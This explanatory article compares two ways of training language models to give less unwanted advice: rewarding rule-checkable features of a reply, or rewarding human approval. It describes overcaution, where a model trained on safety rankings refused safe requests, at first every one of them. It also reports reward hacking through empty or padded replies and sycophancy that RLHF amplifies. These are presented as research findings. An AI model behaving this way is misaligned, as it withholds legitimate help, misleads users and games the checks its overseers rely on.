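# Training language models to give less unwanted advice by rewarding checkable features

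## What unwanted advice is and how rewards shape a model's replies

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often respond to complaints with advice. Suppose a user writes, "My manager took credit for my report again. I'm so tired of this." A model could reply, "That sounds exhausting, especially as it isn't the first time. What happened?" Or it could advise the user to keep dated drafts, copy a colleague into emails, raise the matter at the next one-to-one meeting and go to human resources if nothing changes. The user didn't ask for advice. Only some people would welcome it anyway, and the message gives the model little indication of whether this user would.

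Developers can change this habit through training. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from a stage in which the model writes replies, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The developer chooses what the score measures, which can be how much someone likes the reply when they read it, whether the reply has a property that a program can check (such as whether it recommends an action), or whether the user is better off later. No published experiment appears to have trained a model specifically against unsolicited advice and then tested the result with independent human raters, so most of the evidence on what to score comes from related tasks.

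### Advice, unsolicited advice and unwanted advice

Advice here means a statement that recommends or prescribes an action to the user. "Keep dated drafts" is advice, and so is the softer "you might want to keep dated drafts". "Managers who do this often do it to everyone" is not advice, even if the user draws a lesson from it. Suggestions phrased as questions are borderline. "Have you thought about telling your manager how you feel?" is grammatically a question, but it has most of the force of a recommendation. Anyone counting advice needs a rule for such cases.

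Unsolicited advice is advice the user did not ask for, and a reader can often identify it from the conversation. Unwanted advice is advice the user would rather not have received, which may not be clear from the text alone. If the user in the example only wanted to vent, the list of steps is both unsolicited and unwanted.

Unsolicited advice is not always unwanted. Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot to add type annotations to a function, and the chatbot does so but also warns that the function will return the wrong answer for some inputs. Most programmers would be grateful for the warning, even though they didn't ask for it. Solicited advice can also be unwanted. If the user ends the complaint about the manager with "What am I supposed to do?", the question may only express exasperation, in which case the user doesn't want a numbered plan. Even a sincere request can lead to unwanted advice,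 as when the chatbot recommends the human resources department that has already dismissed the complaint.

Moralising means judging the user's conduct or feelings, as in "resentment like this is unfair to your colleagues". It recommends nothing, so it isn't advice, but it can still annoy the user. A routine referral is a standard suggestion to see a professional, such as "consider speaking to a therapist about workplace stress". Referrals are advice under the definition above, but developers sometimes require them as a precaution. Counting all advice against a model will therefore penalise some sentences that its developer told it to write.

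### Evidence that models over-advise

The most direct recent evidence comes from *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026). GPT-4.1 played seven invented caregivers who had learned that same day that a close relative had dementia, and who had no family or friends to support them. Each had a set profile of personality, coping style, resilience, confidence in coping and reactance (a disposition to resist being told what to do). Every caregiver talked with each of four models as advisers, for up to ten turns a side, which made 28 conversations. GPT-5.4 then read the transcripts and counted behaviours that counsellors regard as counterproductive in a crisis. One was "premature problem-solving", meaning that the adviser offered solutions, advice or action plans before exploring the caregiver's situation.

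| Adviser | Premature problem-solving per conversation (95% interval) | Mean words per turn | Adviser's words for each word from the caregiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 (0.43–1.71) | 313 | 1.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 (0.29–1.29) | 354 | 1.88 |
| Mistral Medium | 4.29 (3.00–5.14) | 587 | 3.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 (0.29–1.29) | 276 | 1.79 |

Fonseca and colleagues conclude that all four models tended to move to solutions too early. The counts firmly support this for Mistral Medium. In five of its seven conversations, the grader labelled none of the model's turns as a question, though it could give each turn only one label. The fault was much milder in the other three models, which moved to solutions too early about once per conversation or less. The models were more alike in being long-winded, since 89% of all adviser turns ran past 160 words.

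The grader also looked for "rushing past emotion", where the adviser moves on from a painful disclosure without acknowledging it, and found no instance in any conversation. So the models acknowledged the feeling and then gave advice. The two replies at the start of this section differ more clearly than replies usually do in practice. A single reply usually contains both sympathy and a list of steps, and rewarding sympathy would not remove the list.

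The simulation limits what we can conclude from these numbers. No human checked the counts, and the single grader came from the same company as one of the four advisers. The study used one scenario, and each model talked with each caregiver once. The caregivers had come for help, so the study measures advice given too early rather than advice nobody requested. It also gives no evidence that the early advice did harm. Fonseca and colleagues found no reliable difference between the four advisers on any of three measures of the caregivers' emotions, although Mistral Medium jumped to solutions more than four times as often as any other. With only seven caregivers, they could easily have missed a difference, and they warn that a simulated caregiver's apparent relief may echo the adviser's soothing language. They ran the models with minimal instructions rather than through consumer apps, between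 June and August 2026, when GPT-4.1 was already more than a year old.

An earlier paper, *GPTCoach* (Jörke, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), shows what instructions alone can achieve. It describes a chatbot built on GPT-4 to help people become more physically active. The researchers first interviewed 12 health professionals and 10 potential clients, and concluded that a coach should be facilitative and non-prescriptive. They then instructed the chatbot to use motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change. Sixteen people tried the chatbot in a laboratory session. Trained human coders labelled its behaviour using a standard counselling code that separates advice given with permission from advice given without it.

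The coders found 93% of the labelled behaviours consistent with the method or neutral, a higher share than for GPT-4 without the special design. The other 7% or so broke counselling principles, which the design was meant to prevent. The code also counts confrontation as a breach, so the share of unpermitted advice may be smaller. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current models. It does suggest that a careful prompt can remove most unwanted advice in a narrow setting, and that training is worth the extra effort only if it improves on such a prompt.

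### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, pairing rules with sample replies marked as compliant or as violations. OpenAI uses several samples to discourage unrequested advice. In one, a teenager complains of being grounded for coming home 15 minutes late. OpenAI rejects a reply that explains the purpose of grounding and suggests homework, because of its "almost lecturing tone". In another, a user asks for help with algebra while a television plays in the background, and OpenAI calls a suggestion to turn it off a "presumptuous judgment". In conversations about mental health, OpenAI wants the model to help the user "feel heard" rather than focus on fixing the problem.

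In a sample very similar to the message about the manager, a user says they hate a coworker who types slowly, and the compliant reply begins by agreeing that this sounds frustrating. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sample illustrates a rule about abuse. The reply that OpenAI rejects mocks the coworker.

In other examples, OpenAI favors advice the user didn't request. A user whose father died last year writes that friends seem tired of hearing about it but doesn't ask for anything, and OpenAI approves a reply that suggests a support group, a therapist, a journal and planting a tree. When another user remarks that they are still bad at drawing faces, the compliant reply gives exercises, and OpenAI marks a purely reassuring reply as a violation because it is unhelpful. A third user asks for a resignation letter, and the compliant reply, before drafting it, points out that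 quitting would delay the user's plan to buy a home. If a user on a video call leaves a pan on a lit stove, the model should keep quiet at first and speak up once black smoke appears. For legal, medical and financial questions, OpenAI calls for a disclaimer, a recommendation to seek licensed help, or both.

The grieving user and the grounded teenager both complain without asking for anything, but OpenAI accepts suggestions in one case and rejects them in the other. The difference depends partly on tone and partly on a judgment about what each person needs, so a rater could not apply these samples by counting recommendations.

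These samples come from the version of 27 October 2025, which OpenAI has since revised. For the revision of 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes on relationships with teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own limits, along with small edits. None of the listed changes mentions advice or lecturing. The document describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call it a "north star" toward which OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems. *SpecEval* (2025) points to significant gaps between such documents and the models' behaviour, citing an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering even though the company's own rules discouraged flattery.

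### How a reward changes a model's replies

Reinforcement learning is one way to narrow such a gap. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a reply to a message, and the reply receives a numerical score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-reward replies more likely and low-reward replies less likely, and repeats this over many thousands of messages. The policy receives no explanation of the score, so if replies with lists score higher, it will write more lists, whatever the reason for the higher scores.

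An approval reward depends on how much a person, a simulated user or a model of human preferences likes the reply when it is read. Asking a person to score every reply would take far too long, so developers usually train a preference reward model. They show people pairs of replies to the same message, record which one each person prefers, and train a second model to predict the choices. The standard way to turn choices into scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives reply A the score r(A) and reply B the score r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

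P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two replies' scores. Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of people will choose the higher-scoring reply, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer the list of steps to the simple acknowledgement of the user's frustration. The reward model will then learn to score the list about 0.85 higher, and the policy will learn to send the list to everyone who writes that message, including people who would prefer the acknowledgement. The score also omits the raters' reasons. Some may have imagined needing a plan, while others may have mistaken length for effort. There is some precedent for the second reason, since Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from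 Human Feedback* notes that early training on human preferences made replies longer for marginal gains in preference.

A verifiable reward replaces the model of preferences with a checking function, which returns 1 if the reply passes and 0 if it fails. Lambert contrasts a request to explain opportunity cost, where someone has to judge clarity and helpfulness, with a request for the sum of all primes below 20, where a few lines of code can find the final answer and compare it with 77. For programming tasks, the check is often a set of tests that the code must pass. Lambert and his co-authors, who coined the term, first planned to call these "ground truth" rewards, but a checking function can also handle tasks with more than one right answer. Many programs can pass the same tests, and many differently worded replies can satisfy an instruction about form. For example, a reply can express sympathy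 in many ways and still follow the rule "recommends no action".

Simple code cannot reliably detect a recommendation, however, because English has too many ways to make one. Developers can instead ask a second language model whether the reply recommends an action, and convert its yes or no into a number. This number has the same form in training as a verifiable reward, but unlike a code check for the number 77, the grading model can misread the reply.

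Whatever the source of the reward, the training procedure has to decide which replies count as good. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does this by comparison. The policy writes several replies to one message, each reply earns its reward, and the procedure subtracts the group's mean:

advantage of a reply = its reward − mean reward of the group

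The original version also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Replies with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. Suppose the policy writes four replies to the message about the manager, and only one contains no recommendation. If a reply earns 1 for containing no recommendation and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.25. Without that division, the reply with no recommendation gets an advantage of +0.75, and each of the others gets −0.25.

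If all four replies to a message recommend something, a yes-or-no mark gives each a reward equal to the mean, and the policy learns nothing from that message. A length limit could cause the same problem. Among the adviser turns that Fonseca and colleagues collected, 89% exceeded 160 words. If a developer penalised replies above that length, and each reply independently had an 89% chance of exceeding it, all four replies would be over the limit in about 63% of groups, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups. A score that falls with each extra recommendation or word would separate replies that a yes-or-no mark treats alike.

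### Features of the reply and features of the user's intent

A checkable feature is a stated property of a reply that a program or a grader can mark present or absent. Some checkable features are response-only, meaning that a grader could mark them without seeing the user's message. Examples include "recommends an action", "refers the user to a professional" and "exceeds 160 words". A grader can mark an intent-dependent feature, such as "gives advice the user did not want", only by deciding what the user wanted.

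"Gives unsolicited advice" can be a checkable feature or an intent-dependent one, depending on the user's message. If the message explicitly asks for advice, or plainly asks for something else, the grader can tell whether advice was requested just by reading it. But if the user writes "I don't know how to handle him any more", the grader must decide whether that was a request, which makes the feature intent-dependent for that message.

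Response-only features are easier to mark consistently, but the grader ignores the user's message. A reward for containing no recommendation gives "That sounds exhausting" the same score after the opening message as after "How do I get my name back on the report?" Used alone, that reward encourages a policy to stop advising people who asked for advice or needed it, a failure called over-suppression here. The policy may also find ways to raise its reward without reducing unwanted advice, such as recasting each recommendation as a question, which is a form of reward hacking. A developer can apply the reward only to messages in which the user is venting, but someone must first judge the intent of each message to sort them.

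An intent-dependent feature comes closer to what users care about, but it requires the grader to guess what the user wants. If the grader is consistently wrong in some way, the policy learns the error. A separate part of the study by Fonseca and colleagues suggests how hard such guesses may be, though the task was different. Four language models read whole conversations and rated the caregivers' psychological traits without having seen the profiles. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a single grader's reliability was 0.87 for broad personality traits, which show in how a person talks, but 0.49 for reactance, which is resistance to being told what to do. Averaging all four graders raised the reactance figure to 0.79, so a panel can recover part of what one grader misses. These numbers do not carry over directly, because reactance is a lasting disposition and wanting advice is a passing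 state. But a grader of unwanted advice would need to detect something close to reactance, and the graders in the study had up to ten turns from each speaker to judge from, whereas the message about the manager is only thirteen words long.

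## The case for rewarding features that can be checked

To stop a chatbot from giving advice to people who are only venting, a developer could ask raters to compare replies and hope that their choices reflect this aim. The developer could instead write the aim as a rule, such as "when the user is venting, acknowledge what they said and recommend nothing", and have a grader check each reply against it.

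Anyone can read the rule and object to it. If it turns out to be too strict, for instance because the chatbot stops mentioning emergency services to people in danger, the developer can add an exception and rescore every reply straight away. A preference reward model has no written rule to read or edit, so a developer has to test it with examples to find out what it rewards, and usually has to collect new comparisons to change that.

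Written rules can also keep unintended preferences out of the reward. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which annotators ranked replies to messages about self-harm. Some annotators favoured replies that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu and colleagues attribute such choices to incomplete instructions, which leave annotators to rely on their own biases. A chatbot trained with a reward model based on those rankings could have learned to recommend the American number to everyone.

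### Scoring four replies to the message about the manager

The two kinds of reward can train a policy toward different behavior. In an invented example, the policy writes four replies to the user whose manager has again taken credit for a report. A feature reward gives a reply +1 for acknowledging what the user said and −1 for recommending an action. A preference reward model scores each reply between 0 and 1.

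| Reply | Feature reward | Advantage | Approval reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All that work, and your manager's name is on it again. No wonder you're tired." | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| "That's infuriating after all your work. Next time, send the report to the whole team yourself." | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.375 |
| "Next time, send the report to the whole team yourself." | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.025 |
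| "I see. Let me know if you need anything." | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.425 |

The advantages are calculated as in GRPO, by subtracting the mean reward from each reward. This leaves the feature rewards unchanged because their mean is 0, but lowers each approval reward by 0.525. GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation, which would rescale the advantages without changing their order.

Training with the feature reward makes sympathy alone more likely and advice alone less likely. Training with the approval reward mainly promotes sympathy followed by advice, which has five times the advantage of sympathy alone. The approval result depends on the assumption that raters like both sympathy and being given something to do. Real raters might score these replies differently.

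One flaw of the feature reward is that it gives "I see. Let me know if you need anything" the same score as sympathetic advice, though most people would probably find the empty reply worse. The developer can see the cause in the rule and could halve the penalty for advice, which would raise sympathetic advice to 0.5 and leave the empty reply at 0. But the group's mean would then be 0.25, so sympathetic advice would have an advantage of 0.25 and training would slightly encourage it. The developer has to decide whether advice or an empty reply is the worse fault and set the weights accordingly.

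Many recent systems use a list of pass-or-fail criteria, called a rubric. In the version that *RubricArmor* (2026) sets out, the reward is the share of criteria that the reply passes:

reward = number of criteria passed ÷ number of criteria

With the criteria "acknowledges what the user said" and "recommends no action", the four replies would score 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The ranking is the same as in the +1 and −1 version, but the scale is narrower. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the difference in scale, so the advantages are identical.

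### How training amplifies what raters prefer

Training on approval can leave a chatbot with a stronger habit than its raters' choices would suggest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this happens. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training against a preference reward model. The paper uses "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with a user's false belief.

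They start from the usual aim of such training, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from the original model. A number β sets how hard training pushes towards reward. If training reaches the best possible balance, each reply's new probability is

new probability = original probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the earlier case, 70% of raters prefer the list of steps, and the reward model scores it about 0.85 higher. Suppose the original model sends the list half the time and a simple acknowledgement otherwise. At β = 1, the trained model sends the list 70% of the time, matching the raters. At β = 2 it does so 84% of the time, and at β = 4, 97%. Harder training makes the model send the list almost every time, even though the raters' opinions haven't changed and three in ten still don't prefer it.

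Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this for any behaviour that can be measured in a reply. For a yes-or-no behaviour, such as agreeing with a false belief, the result is

change in how often it occurs = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

Here p is the share of the original model's replies that show the behaviour, m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) among those replies, and m₀ is the same average among the rest. The behaviour becomes more common if m₁ is larger than m₀. Under light training, m₁ is larger if the replies that show the behaviour have a higher average reward than the rest. Under heavy training, a few replies with extremely high rewards can determine which is larger, because the exponential magnifies them. The behaviour's frequency barely changes if the original model almost always or almost never shows it, since p × (1 − p) is then close to zero.

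Shapira and colleagues consider pairs of replies in which one agrees with a false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they convert the chance that a rater prefers agreement into log-odds, which are positive above 50% and negative below it. If the average of these log-odds is positive, a reward model trained on the raters' preferences will score agreement higher on average.

A developer cannot predict whether the reward model will favour advice just by counting the pairs in which most raters prefer it. Suppose 60% of raters prefer advice in each of three pairs, but 95% prefer acknowledgement in a fourth. The log-odds of preferring advice are about 0.41 in each of the first three pairs and −2.94 in the fourth. Their average is about −0.43, so the reward model would favour acknowledgement even though advice won three of the four pairs.

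These proofs assume idealised conditions in which the reward model has unlimited data and can fit any pattern of scores, the raters' choices follow the same kind of formula that the reward model uses, and training reaches its exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues show that without the assumption about the formula, agreement still gets the higher reward if the raters' tilt is large enough compared with the reward model's error. They acknowledge that limited data, imperfect training and reward hacking could change the predicted effect in practice.

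They also tested the prediction on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies to choose from increased, agreement with the mistake rose on the questions where endorsing replies scored higher and fell on the others. Optimising for approval therefore made the model more truthful on most questions but less truthful on a large minority.

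The general formula also applies to "recommends an action", but the experiment did not test advice. Training on approval would increase advice through this mechanism only if the reward model gave higher scores to responses with advice, and whether raters prefer such responses is a separate question.

Shapira and colleagues argue that their analysis supports feedback based on explicit rules. However, their formula applies to any reward, including one from a rule that misses recommendations phrased as questions. A preference reward model that favours agreement because raters do is working as intended, so more data from similar raters will only make it match their bias more closely. When a rule-based reward favours the wrong reply, the developer can identify the error by the written standard and amend the rule or the grader. This ability to correct errors is the strongest theoretical reason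 to prefer rules, though it depends on someone noticing the error before the policy has learned to exploit it.

### How OpenAI turned a policy into a reward

Rule Based Rewards, a method that Mu and colleagues introduced in 2024, shows how a developer can build such a reward. They used it to train models, now old, to refuse unsafe requests without refusing safe ones. Each stage of the method would have a counterpart in training against unwanted advice.

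The team began with a written policy that sorts messages by the reply they call for. The model should answer safe requests and briefly refuse others, such as requests for help with a crime. If a user writes about wanting to self-harm, the model should respond with sympathy but not give any instructions.

The researchers then broke the policy down into 21 true-or-false statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language". They did this because language models had proved more accurate at answering narrow questions than at rating a reply against a long policy. The policy determines which statements should be true for each kind of message. For example, a brief refusal must contain an apology and avoid judgmental language.

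A language model acts as the grader, reading the message and reply and answering yes or no to each statement. The researchers used the grader's probability of "yes" as the feature, so a doubtful yes counts for less than a clear one. They also combined these probabilities into five broader features, such as the probability that the whole reply is ideal. They labelled 518 replies by hand to refine the grader's instructions.

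The grader's accuracy depended heavily on its size. Across the statements, the smallest model averaged 43.78%, which is worse than chance, and the next two sizes averaged 68.05% and 74.84%. The largest, about the size of GPT-4, reached 93.63%. The researchers measured accuracy on the same labelled set they had used to refine the instructions, so it may be lower on new replies. The trained policy also refused more safe requests when the grader was small.

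One of the 21 statements, "Prescribes Solutions", is true if the reply suggests specific solutions beyond seeking help. The example given is "Have you considered drinking water?", so OpenAI counted a suggestion phrased as a question as advice. In replies to messages about self-harm, the policy treats such solutions as undesirable but requires encouragement to seek professional help. The largest grader classified "Prescribes Solutions" correctly 86.21% of the time, its second-lowest score on any statement, and the next largest did so only 53.78% of the time. Recommendations were evidently harder to recognise than apologies or insults, though today's graders would probably do better. Mu and colleagues do not report whether training reduced this kind of advice.

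To decide how much each feature should count, the researchers needed examples of better and worse replies. They had a model write four replies for each of about 6,700 conversations. For a request that calls for a refusal, these could be an ideal refusal, two refusals with flaws such as a judgmental tone, and a reply containing the forbidden content. Nobody had to rank the replies because the policy already set their order.

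The researchers then fitted a weight for each feature and added the weighted features to a reward for helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The helpfulness reward came from a preference reward model trained on comparisons without unsafe requests. The fitting procedure adjusts the weights so that, as far as possible, the better reply in each pair has a total reward at least 1 higher than the worse one. In the example about the manager, sympathy alone has an approval reward of 0.6, and sympathy with advice has 0.9. To put sympathy alone ahead by 1, the penalty for advice must be at least 1.3, since a penalty of 0.3 would only tie them. With so few weights to fit, the whole step takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 conversations for each kind of message were enough.

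Before training the policy, the team could check how often the total reward ranked a flawed reply above the ideal one. For safe requests, this happened in 1.52% of comparisons with the largest grader and 32.67% with the smallest. The largest grader's rate was lower for the other kinds of message. A developer can therefore catch a bad reward before spending money on training, at least for the kinds of flaws in the synthetic replies. In the last stage, the team trained the policy against the total reward with ordinary reinforcement learning, using an older algorithm than GRPO.

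### What OpenAI's evaluation measured

The researchers compared the result with a model trained only for helpfulness and with one trained on human rankings of replies to the same safety messages. The annotators who ranked the replies knew the policy well and had months of practice.

| Training | Avoided unsafe content | Answered safe requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 |
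| Human safety rankings | 100.00% | 84.70% | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the other two columns and is high only if both are high. The model trained on human rankings lost points because it refused about 15% of safe requests. In one sample it declined to explain how to steal a base in baseball.

Researchers on the team who knew the policy well evaluated these outputs. For each of 353 messages, they labelled the kind of reply it called for and the kind each model gave, without knowing which model had written which reply. The score of 97.1 therefore means that they judged that the model usually followed the policy. They were not independent, and they did not rate how much they liked the replies, so the score is not evidence that users preferred them.

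The size of the improvement also depends on the comparison. Rule Based Rewards beat human rankings by 5.4 points but helpfulness training alone by 1.3, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8 on the two scores. On a separate automated test, the lead over helpfulness training was 2.3 points, although its grader used the same statements as the training reward.

An early failure of the human rankings supports the case for rules. The first model trained on them refused every safe request in the evaluation. The team eventually found that too few of the comparisons for safe requests included a low-ranked refusal, so the reward model had scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The rankings were only 1% of the reward model's data. The researchers had to insert refusals by hand and train again, and the 91.7 in the table comes from the retrained model. A rule against refusing safe requests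 would have penalised each refusal as soon as the policy produced it.

Rules could also correct a reward model's existing bias. In experiments with a smaller policy, the team added the rules to a reward model that had learned to favour caution from human rankings, and refusals of safe requests fell by 16%. If a preference reward model favours advice, a written penalty might similarly offset that, but these experiments concern refusals, which are easier to recognise than recommendations.

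### Where written criteria come from

Shan and Shao (2026) review research on rewards made from written criteria in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They distinguish a constitution, which sets out general principles, from a rubric, which applies them to a particular message. For the complaint about the manager, a constitution might include respect for the user's ability to run their own life, and the rubric might include "does not tell the user how to handle the manager".

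Written criteria can still reflect raters' tastes, because some systems derive the criteria from raters' choices. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) have a model compare preferred and rejected replies and turn the differences into a rubric. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a related idea to emotional support, training a model to write rubrics using 2,800 pairs of replies, each judged by three annotators. If those annotators liked advice, a criterion such as "offers a practical next step" could easily end up in the rubric, though the developer could read it and delete it.

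*DecoupledESC* (2025), which also concerns emotional support, already uses a written rule about advice. Before training, a language model filters pairs of replies, keeping a pair only if the preferred reply doesn't go straight to advice without sympathy. It treats "Try going for a walk" as a typical bad answer to someone in distress. The paper uses this rule to select training data, not as a reward. The rule also allows advice after sympathy, so "That's infuriating after all your work. Next time, send the report to the whole team yourself" would probably pass.

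The most ambitious recent attempt to build a reward from general principles is *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers started from Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave. A Claude model converted the document into 329 criteria, each with a scoring scale and notes for the grader. The researchers wanted each criterion to measure a single behaviour, with higher scores always meaning more of it, so excessively harsh feedback and excessively soft feedback became separate criteria. On a single scale from harsh to soft, the best score would be somewhere in the middle.

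The experiments used 89 of these criteria and three fairly small open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored candidate replies on the criteria and also ranked them when given the full constitution. The researchers then fitted weights so that the weighted sum of the scores predicted the rankings. They could change any weight, use the new reward to pick the best reply from each set, and train the model to imitate those replies.

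Although the constitution discourages sycophancy, the weight fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive, so the reward would have encouraged sycophantic replies. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. A model can therefore fail to apply principles it has just been given. The researchers could see the weight and replace it with a penalty, whereas with an ordinary reward model they would have needed to run tests to discover the problem. Increasing the penalty made all three models' ratings of a piece of writing depend less on whether the user claimed to like it. This was also true for arguments, although the training examples contained only poems and mathematical solutions.

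Gaebler and colleagues also tested whether a rubric could block a bias they had deliberately added. They took rankings of which of two jobs to recommend to a person and altered a growing share of them to match gender stereotypes. GPT-OSS models trained with ordinary reward models learned much of the bias, while those trained with the rubric changed little, and results for the other two models were similar. The rubric measured whether a reply treated men and women differently but had no criterion for which group got which job, so the reward had little way to represent the stereotype. A reward for advice could benefit from the same restriction. If the rubric has no criterion for length, for example, raters who mistake length for effort have fewer ways to influence the reward, though criteria that correlate with length could still introduce some of that bias.

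This comparison was not entirely even. The researchers fitted the rubric's weights to 200 of the job rankings and to unaltered rankings from three other tasks, which diluted the job rankings. They trained the ordinary reward models only on job rankings, 400 of them. Some of the rubric's resistance may come from that difference.

The researchers used a language model to judge the trained models' replies for political lean, helpfulness and harm, and simple comparisons of the models' answers to measure sycophancy and gender bias. No human raters judged the replies, and none of the experiments targeted advice. Picking the best reply from a fixed set also tests a reward less severely than reinforcement learning does, because in reinforcement learning the policy can keep searching for new ways to score well. Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether their rewards would still work under those conditions.

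### Whether advice can be specified well enough

Rules are most useful when a developer can say exactly what a bad reply looks like. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits behaviour that can be broken into explicit, easily judged statements, but may be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay. Replying well to someone who is upset seems closer to writing an essay than to refusing a request for malware. A reply can acknowledge the problem, give no advice and still sound cold or formulaic.

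Defenders of rules can answer that the developer only has to define the fault, not a good reply. "Recommends an action" is a fairly narrow statement, even if graders sometimes miss recommendations. Mu and colleagues suggest using rules for faults that are easy to detect and human preferences for qualities that are hard to define. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) takes a similar approach to counselling conversations, adding written penalties to a preference model. On this view, developers should limit how much of the reward comes from rules, but can still use rules to discourage unwanted advice.

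But a fault that is easy to detect may not be the one the developer cares about. Gaebler and colleagues' first criterion for sycophancy looked for signs such as praise, but praise is sometimes deserved, and penalising it could have made the models withhold deserved praise without making their judgments more independent. They replaced it with a grader that removes the user's opinion from the message, obtains a fresh reply, and checks whether the model's verdict has changed. Recommendations, like praise, are sometimes what the user needs. However, there is no obvious equivalent of removing the user's opinion, because what makes advice unwanted is often something the user never wrote.

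OpenAI's method handles part of this problem by applying different rules to different messages, so the same feature can count for or against a reply. Encouragement to seek professional help is required after a message about wanting to self-harm, but undesirable in a brief refusal to help with a crime. A developer could likewise penalise recommendations after a complaint and reward them after a question, but would still need to sort the messages. When OpenAI's automatic system sorted the training messages, human labels agreed with 96% of those it marked as needing a sympathetic refusal, 90% of those it marked for a brief refusal, and 85% of those it marked as safe to answer. The system used a detailed written list of what counts as an unsafe request. A developer who wants to separate complaints from requests for help would first have to write a comparable list and decide how to classify ambiguous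 messages such as "I don't know how to handle him any more".

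## The case for keeping human approval in the reward

The user's reaction is the most direct evidence of whether a reply contained unwanted advice, and a rule such as "recommends no action" only approximates that reaction. Developers who want to keep approval in the reward can argue that approval measures unwanted advice directly. On this view, nobody has to decide whether a message like "I don't know how to handle him any more" asks for advice if the person who wrote it can react to the reply.

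In most training, though, the person judging a reply did not write the message and can only guess what its author wanted. The argument is therefore stronger for feedback from real users than for feedback from hired raters or models that imitate them.

A second argument for keeping human approval is that people's choices between replies reflect qualities that nobody has listed in a rubric. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, written mostly by researchers at the healthcare company Sword Health, argues that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. It cites a finding that psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated chatbot replies against a shared rubric. But they might disagree just as much without a rubric, and a preference model would then learn an average of their conflicting tastes.

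A reward can combine human approval with checkable features. OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards do this by adding weighted features to the score from a preference reward model. Such hybrids differ in how much approval counts and in what stops the policy from exploiting it.

### Approval as a minimum standard

Training on checks alone can produce replies that pass the checks but have almost no content. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) describe a case of this in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*. At the Russian company T-Tech, they trained a model to follow instructions on things such as a reply's format, length and wording. A program checked each reply, and the model learned to write minimal, empty text that passed. The task did not involve advice, but a reply like "I see. Let me know if you need anything" would exploit a rule against recommendations in the same way.

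Tsymboi and colleagues kept the check and added approval as a minimum standard. For each message, they averaged a preference reward model's scores for a teacher model's replies. They penalized the policy's reply if it passed the check but scored below that average. They report that this prevented the collapse into empty replies, and that the trained model's score on a Russian test of instruction following rose from 0.787 to 0.827.

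In the invented example of the four replies about the manager, the preference model gave 0.6 to the reply that only offered sympathy and 0.1 to the empty reply. Both pass the check "recommends no action", but a minimum score of 0.5 would penalise only the empty one. Approval above the minimum earns no extra reward, so training doesn't encourage the policy to exploit the preference model's quirks to score higher.

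The minimum could also penalise the reply the developer wants, which is sympathy alone. Suppose the teacher usually sympathises and then gives advice, and the preference model scores such replies at 0.9. The mean would then be close to 0.9, and sympathy alone would incur the penalty. To avoid this, the developer would have to calculate the mean only from teacher replies that pass the check.

T-Tech's experience also shows why approval needs limits. In experiments on general conversation with a smaller model, the team used a preference reward model as the only reward. The reward model scored long replies higher, so the policy began adding extra questions of its own and answering them. The team fixed this by penalising excess length and keeping the policy closer to the original model.

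### How Dynalize corrects a preference model

The Sword Health researchers give approval a larger role. Their method, Dynalize, trains the policy to maximise a preference model's score, but subtracts penalties that a second language model writes while training is under way:

reward = preference-model score − 0.5 × number of active penalties that the reply triggers

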